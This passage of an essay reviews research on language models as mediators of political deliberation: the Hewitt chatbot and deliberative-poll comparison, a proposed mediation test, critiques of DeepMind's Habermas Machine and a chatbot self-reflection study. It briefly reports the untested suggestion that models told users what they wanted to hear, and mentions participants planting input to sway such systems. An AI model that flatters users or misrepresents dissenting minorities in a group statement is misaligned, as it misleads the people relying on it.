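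Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 people to discuss either some of these proposals or an unrelated subject, travel, with a language model. Each person talked with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of the people who had one said it had changed their views.

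Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as it had in the polls, both on national politics and on how chatbots should behave. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the similarity seems to come from discussing the issues.

The AI conversations did not bring the parties closer together, however. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 2 per cent of the time). After the AI conversations it grew by 0.03 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.71).

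The same shift in average opinion can narrow the gap between two parties or leave it unchanged. Suppose Democrats start at 7 and Republicans at 3. If a deliberative poll moves Democrats to 7.3 and Republicans to 3.7, the average shift is 0.5 points and the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6. If a chatbot moves both parties up by 0.5, the average shift is the same but the gap is still 4. A developer who checked only the average shift would miss this difference.

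Opinions overall also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, but less spread out in the polls. The increase after the AI conversations was not clearly larger than the increase among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that the chatbots pushed people apart. The comparison of partisan gaps was not preregistered and needs repeating.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. Not having to answer an opponent in a private chat may matter just as much. A poll also offers experts, briefing materials and far more than ten minutes of discussion. The models had no instruction to mediate or find common ground, so the result doesn't show that a system such as the Habermas Machine would fail to narrow the gap.

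The benchmark also has limits. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and a poll's results go out of date as circumstances change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. Of their 65 proposals, 34 were about chatbots rather than the usual disputes between parties. A model might also move people away from a poll's result by giving them better information. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences individually and advise against training models to match the polls.

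How much people like a conversation may be a poor guide to its effect on their views. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most questions about how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was, but the researchers found no reliable differences in how the six models changed people's views.

### A test that covers all four problems

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model can build common ground between Democrats and Republicans on taxes and benefits. They form groups of six, with three from each party, and randomly assign each group to a model, a professional mediator or a control condition in which members only read one another's opinions.

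The comparison should give the professionals a fair chance. Unlike the novices in the *Science* experiment, each mediator would be experienced and have time to question members privately, and the model could ask questions too. The test would then run as follows:

1. Everyone answers a set of policy questions on a scale from 0 to 10, rates the other party on a feeling thermometer and writes an opinion.
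2. The model or mediator drafts a statement, receives the members' critiques and revises it.
3. An editor who doesn't know the author rewrites the statement in a standard style and length. One Democrat and one Republican check that its claims are still the same. Half of the groups see the original and half see the edited version, without learning who wrote either.
4. Members rate their agreement and the quality of the writing separately. They then consider ten concrete proposals that divide the parties, and say whether the statement supports each one and whether they would accept it.
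5. Another model predicts all these answers beforehand. The researchers compare its predictions with the members' answers and with a simple guess based on popularity, but only the members' answers count towards the result.
6. A separate sample takes part in a new deliberative poll on the same policy questions.
7. Everyone repeats the policy questions, the thermometer and the ten proposals after one month and again after three, because warmth towards the other party has often faded within a week.

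The ten proposals are the main protection against vague and trivial statements. For each proposal, the researchers calculate the share of each party who think the statement supports it and would accept it, and take the lower share. They do the same for people who think the statement rules the proposal out and would accept that. Suppose 90 per cent of each party endorse "a fairer tax system that rewards work". If 80 per cent of Democrats but only 15 per cent of Republicans think this supports a higher top rate of tax and would accept one, the statement scores 15 per cent on that proposal. A less popular statement that scores 60 per cent on several proposals would have built more common ground.

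The edited versions show whether any lead the model has comes from its prose. Researchers can compare their results with the deliberative poll on both the direction in which average opinion moves and the gap between the parties. If the model's groups converge but their average opinion moves in the opposite direction from the poll's, the researchers should check the statements for factual errors and one-sided arguments before calling the result a success.

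The test needs to be fairly large. Suppose the main outcome is how far each member moves towards the other party's average position. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between two conditions (d = 0.2) at the usual threshold, the standard formula gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people in each condition

Members of a group influence one another, so six people from the same group provide less information than six strangers. If their answers correlate at 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many people, or 588 in each condition. If a quarter of them drop out before the last follow-up, the researchers need to recruit 784. That makes 131 groups in each condition and 2,358 people in total, plus those in the deliberative poll. Twenty-two professional mediators could handle their share with about six groups each. This would be expensive, but Tessler and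 colleagues' experiments involved more than twice as many people.

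## Objections to aiming at agreement

A statement could pass every part of that test and still be one the group would be better off without. Whether groups should aim at agreement depends on values as well as evidence. The case for unifying text can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A group is better off when it is less divided.
2. A text that its members jointly endorse makes it less divided.
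3. A language model may write that text on the group's behalf.

Critics have objected to all three, often with the Habermas Machine in mind.

### Is less division better?

The usual defence of agreement is that people must often cooperate and need it to do so. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* finds this idea behind several theories of argument. In these theories, exchanging reasons may align people's beliefs and plans while also bringing them closer to the truth.

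Tessler and colleagues give the example of how the United States allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, people worried that the system was unfair, for instance to the elderly. Patients, experts and advocates argued over many rounds of consultation and produced a formula that weighs ten factors, which both doctors and patient groups praised. The process took 20 years, which makes a faster mediator appealing.

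People can act together without agreeing. A vote settles what a town will do even if 49 per cent of its residents still think the decision is wrong, as long as they accept the vote as a fair way to decide.

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), Chantal Mouffe doubts that full agreement is possible. According to a summary by INVENT, a European research project on culture, she argues that nobody can remove conflict from politics and that no rational consensus can include everyone. On this view, a text that claims to speak for a whole society must leave somebody out.

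Mouffe instead proposes "agonistic" democracy, from the Greek word for a contest. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she explains that opponents in such a democracy are adversaries, not enemies. They fight each other's ideas vigorously but never question each other's right to defend them.

Mouffe's objection is to reducing ideological polarisation, and most of the case against affective polarisation still stands. She would worry about a group statement that blurs the difference between two parties, but she should not worry about a courteous reply that concedes nothing, because it treats the other person as a legitimate opponent.

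Mouffe's view also requires some agreement. She holds that democracy rests on a "conflictual consensus", and that people who reject this consensus remain enemies and cannot join the contest. She could welcome unifying text such as a joint promise by rival parties to accept the result of an election.

Defenders of deliberation also reply that if every settlement only reflects which side had more power, it is hard to explain why some settlements are more legitimate than others. Mouffe can answer that a fair contest has rules, but she then needs to justify those rules with reasons both sides could accept, which is close to what the defenders wanted.

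Another objection is that the middle position may be unjust. In 1787 the delegates drafting the United States Constitution disagreed about whether to count enslaved people when dividing seats in the House of Representatives. Southern delegates wanted to count them in full, which would have given slaveholding states more power, while many northern delegates wanted to leave them out. They agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population. That formula might have had a high bridging score among the delegates, but enslaved people had no say in it. Even a minority veto protects only the people the organisers include in the group.

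The middle position may also be false. Suppose one camp believes humans have caused all the global warming since the late nineteenth century, and the other believes they have caused none of it. The midpoint is "about half", but the evidence is that humans have caused essentially all of it. The first camp would have to give up a true belief to reach the compromise.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that, in designing the Habermas Machine, they put combining opinions fairly ahead of the quality of those opinions. They suggest giving participants better information first. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, heard from diverse experts, and a model could answer participants' questions from a set of balanced documents. They also warn that providing information this way could become a means of "cooking the books" against a minority. A group that disputes the facts will probably also dispute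 the choice of documents, so this approach works best where both sides already trust the same sources.

### Does endorsing a text bring a group together?

Palomo Hernández argues that DeepMind's researchers misunderstood Habermas when they named their system after him. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people give reasons and are open to persuasion, from strategic action, in which they only try to impose their position. Communicative action depends on openness to agreement, but it doesn't have to end in agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable".

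If this reading is right, a jointly endorsed text is poor evidence that people deliberated well. According to Palomo Hernández, participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always in private. They never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. A post on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, likewise calls the researchers' view of deliberation overly simple.

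*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, by Volpe, also draws on Habermas's theory. Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but sees problems with using it to generate consensus. The problems concern what kind of agreement results, whether it is morally inclusive, and the idea of rationality built into the system. Volpe expects them to affect human autonomy in practice.

Habermas himself rejected the association with DeepMind's Habermas Machine. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) summarises a report in the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in which he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) adds that he had not given his approval. DeepMind replied that it did not intend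 to use the name for any future project or service.

The philosophers' objection doesn't show that the system fails at what it was designed to do. Group members' critiques changed the revised statements, so members exchanged some reasons, though in edited form. Their positions also shifted, which is evidence against Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine treats people's preferences as fixed. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. But reading an opinion is much less demanding than arguing with its author, and nobody has compared the machine with a well-run discussion among participants. Someone who values discussion for its own sake would not accept convergence as the measure of success anyway.

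Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine always picks a winning statement, so it can't end with the finding that the two sides are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and they cite Mouffe on the value of showing legitimate differences. They point out that in linguistics, common ground means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, meant to prepare for a later vote or negotiation.

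Such a system could describe a disagreement accurately and still win the simulated election, because both sides can endorse an accurate description. But the model has to generate that description first, and the raters whose preferences trained the system were judging statements of a group's opinion. A designer who wants honest reports of disagreement should probably ask for them explicitly.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, make the broader objection that AI mediation depoliticises disputes by treating a conflict between social groups as a technical problem and leaving out the parties, unions and movements that normally fight over it. The result, they argue, is "deliberation without citizens", in which individuals send opinions to a machine owned by a large company. They would rather strengthen parties, unions and movements,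 and the open contest between them.

Their own observations come from the European Citizens' Panels, where members of the public discuss European Union policy. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, the organisers gave participants goggles for meeting inside a virtual European Commission, but the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. At another panel, on studying and training abroad, the organisers used an image generator to create portraits of the people the policy was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly absent from the panels.

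Those two episodes are a fair warning about gadgets that give an appearance of inclusion. They are weak evidence about machine-written statements, because neither involved a model drafting a joint text. A mediating model also does not have to bypass organised groups. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked through a network of civil society organisations, and Tessler and colleagues suggest uses in school boards, universities, neighbourhood associations and negotiations between political parties.

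The complaint is stronger when a government consults thousands of people individually and then cites their statement against a union or a protest movement. The statement may be accurate, but nobody who signed it can call a strike or stand for election if the government ignores it.

Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy between participants, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice without that trust. The Habermas Machine experiments measured only changes in participants' positions on issues, so they support the claim that endorsing a text makes a group less divided only in the sense that its members disagree less about issues.

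### May a model speak for the group?

Many group statements begin with "we", even when some members disagree. In the Habermas Machine session on compulsory voting, one of the five participants still disagreed at the end. A statement beginning "We believe" would misreport that person's view, and readers couldn't tell from it that anyone had disagreed.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, imagines 200 people discussing urban transport, twelve of whom argue for disability access. The model's draft mentions "inclusive design" but omits the core of their argument, a requirement for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. If the other 188 people endorse the draft, it has 94 per cent support, and an official could easily conclude that the group had dealt with disability.

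To prevent this, Zaghouani would score candidate statements on more than endorsement:

score = (w₁ × endorsement) + (w₂ × coverage) + (w₃ × diversity) − (w₄ × erasure)

Coverage measures how closely the statement matches each cluster of similar opinions. Diversity measures this for minority clusters, with more weight on those whose concerns are distinctive or important to participants. Erasure penalises leaving out important criticisms. The four weights (w₁ to w₄) set how much each part counts, and organisers and participants' representatives would agree on acceptable ranges for them in advance.

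Each statement would also list the conflicts it had not resolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. To check whether an opinion had influenced a clause, the software would regenerate the clause without that opinion and compare the two versions.

Nobody has tested this scheme. The formula measures coverage by similarity of meaning, so a clause saying that wheelchair-accessible vehicles cost too much might closely match the twelve people's opinions while rejecting their demand. The suggested veto would not help them either, because forcing a reconsideration takes 20 per cent of active participants, or 40 people out of 200. The twelve would have to rely on challenging the clause.

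A simpler precaution is to publish the vote next to the statement, along with a short dissent by those who voted against it. Appeal courts in many countries do something similar when their judges disagree. This takes almost no extra work and would make a false claim of unanimity harder to maintain.

Another objection is that the designers make political choices that participants can't see. Palomo Hernández identifies several in the DeepMind experiments. The researchers wrote sample questions, and a model generated the rest from them. One asked whether it would be good to "further increase taxes for corporations", and the word "further" could imply that taxes had already risen a lot. The researchers also removed questions they thought likely to provoke extremist views, without explaining what counted as extremist. And because they looked for "potentially divisive" questions, they left out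 things that nearly everyone accepts, although many reforms began by challenging such things.

Palomo Hernández grants that a group could choose its own questions and still use the Habermas Machine. That would remove the worst of the agenda problem. He also criticises the designers for defining fairness as the highest average agreement, but that definition fits the machine's 2022 predecessor better than the machine itself, which counts predicted rankings as votes.

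One of the three safeguards Tessler and colleagues offer is to let organisers adjust the rule for combining preferences, for instance to give a minority more influence. This makes an important choice visible, but somebody still has to make it, and Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such a system.

Letting members inspect and correct the machine's predictions of their preferences is the most direct protection against being misread. With 16 candidate statements, each member would have a manageable 16 predictions to check. But people may not bother, since very few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion even though they could correct their AI agents at any time. Tessler and colleagues also suggest having the system ask a member a question whenever a prediction is uncertain, which seems more promising because it doesn't depend on the member spotting the error.

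One plan for large groups is to merge the statements of small tables in stages, so that people can check each step. The seating then affects which points survive. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 residents want wheelchair-accessible buses, and that each table of ten leaves out any point that only one member raises. If the organisers put the 60 residents at separate tables, their demand disappears in the first round. If they sit together at six tables, it reaches the next round from all six. With random seating, about 12 of the 100 tables would have at least two of these residents and pass the demand on. Residents who checked could see where their point had disappeared, but the organisers would need a rule for putting it back.

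Some people will not want a machine to mediate, whatever the safeguards. The survey of 1,850 people in Germany described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found this reluctance especially among AI sceptics. If these people stay away, the group statement will leave out their views on every subject, and changing the voting rule cannot recover them.

Tessler and colleagues hope that clear explanations and visible predictions will reduce this distrust. They cite a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions on an automated platform about as highly as those with human moderators. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is encouraging, but these participants had agreed to take part. A public body could let people choose between a human mediator and the machine, and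 compare the groups who choose each.

Participants can also plant input to sway the result, and researchers including Gudiño-Rosero are studying how to make these systems more resistant to this.

### Helping people think and leaving the writing to them

Some tools don't write a joint text. Low and colleagues describe Polis as mapping a disagreement instead of reducing it to one statement. A set of statements can do something similar in prose. A model can also help people prepare for a discussion that they then hold without it.

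Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this last idea with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a neutral introduction to one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

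- Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences and not press anyone to change their mind.
- Others answered similar questions in writing, without a chatbot.
- The control group watched an unrelated video.

Afterwards, each group discussed the policy by text chat with no AI involved. The researchers scored the messages with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. Messages earn credit for justifying a position, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus, among other things. For example, just writing "I'm against it" scores poorly, while accepting the benefits of facial recognition but proposing to limit it to searches with a warrant scores well.

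Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than the control group (d = 0.31), so about 62 per cent of them scored above the typical control group. They also did better than groups that had answered the questions in writing (d = 0.27), while writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38 over the control group). Groups without opposing views scored about the same in all three conditions.

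Writing alone may even have done some harm, since participants who answered the questions without a chatbot ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video (d = 0.14). This fits an older theory that people reasoning alone tend to collect arguments for what they already believe. A chatbot that asks what an opponent would say provides some of the challenge that normally comes from another person.

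The table compares how opinions moved on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the widest gap in each group during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The chatbot seems to have affected when people reconsidered, but not how much they changed their minds overall. The direction of change was also similar in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the chatbot did not push people towards its own view. Groups that had used it narrowed their differences the most, but the significance tests for those figures are for the change within each condition, not the differences between conditions.

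The main result depends on scores that Gemma 4, the Google model behind the chatbot, gave to the discussions. It may have given higher scores to the style of reasoning that the chatbot had just encouraged. Li and colleagues found its scores consistent with those of another Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages, but a full set of human ratings would be more convincing. Improvements in individual parts of the index, such as respect for counterarguments, were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

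The effects on feelings were smaller, and not all of them lasted. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17). After the discussion, the difference in empathy was the same size, but the difference in understanding was no longer statistically significant. By then, participants in all three conditions gave similar answers to most questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of what the discussion later gave everyone. That is plausible, and it would mean that the chatbot is most useful for improving the discussion itself.

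This approach avoids several of the objections. Participants argue with one another directly, they can finish in disagreement, and nobody uses machine-written text to represent them. But designers still influence the conversation through the chatbot's instructions, and a chat among three strangers is no substitute for the parties and unions that Oleart and Palomo Hernández want to strengthen. In this experiment, everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, but in a real town many people would skip the preparation. The groups also didn't have to produce a document, whereas negotiators who need a treaty or a party platform would still have to decide who writes the first draft.
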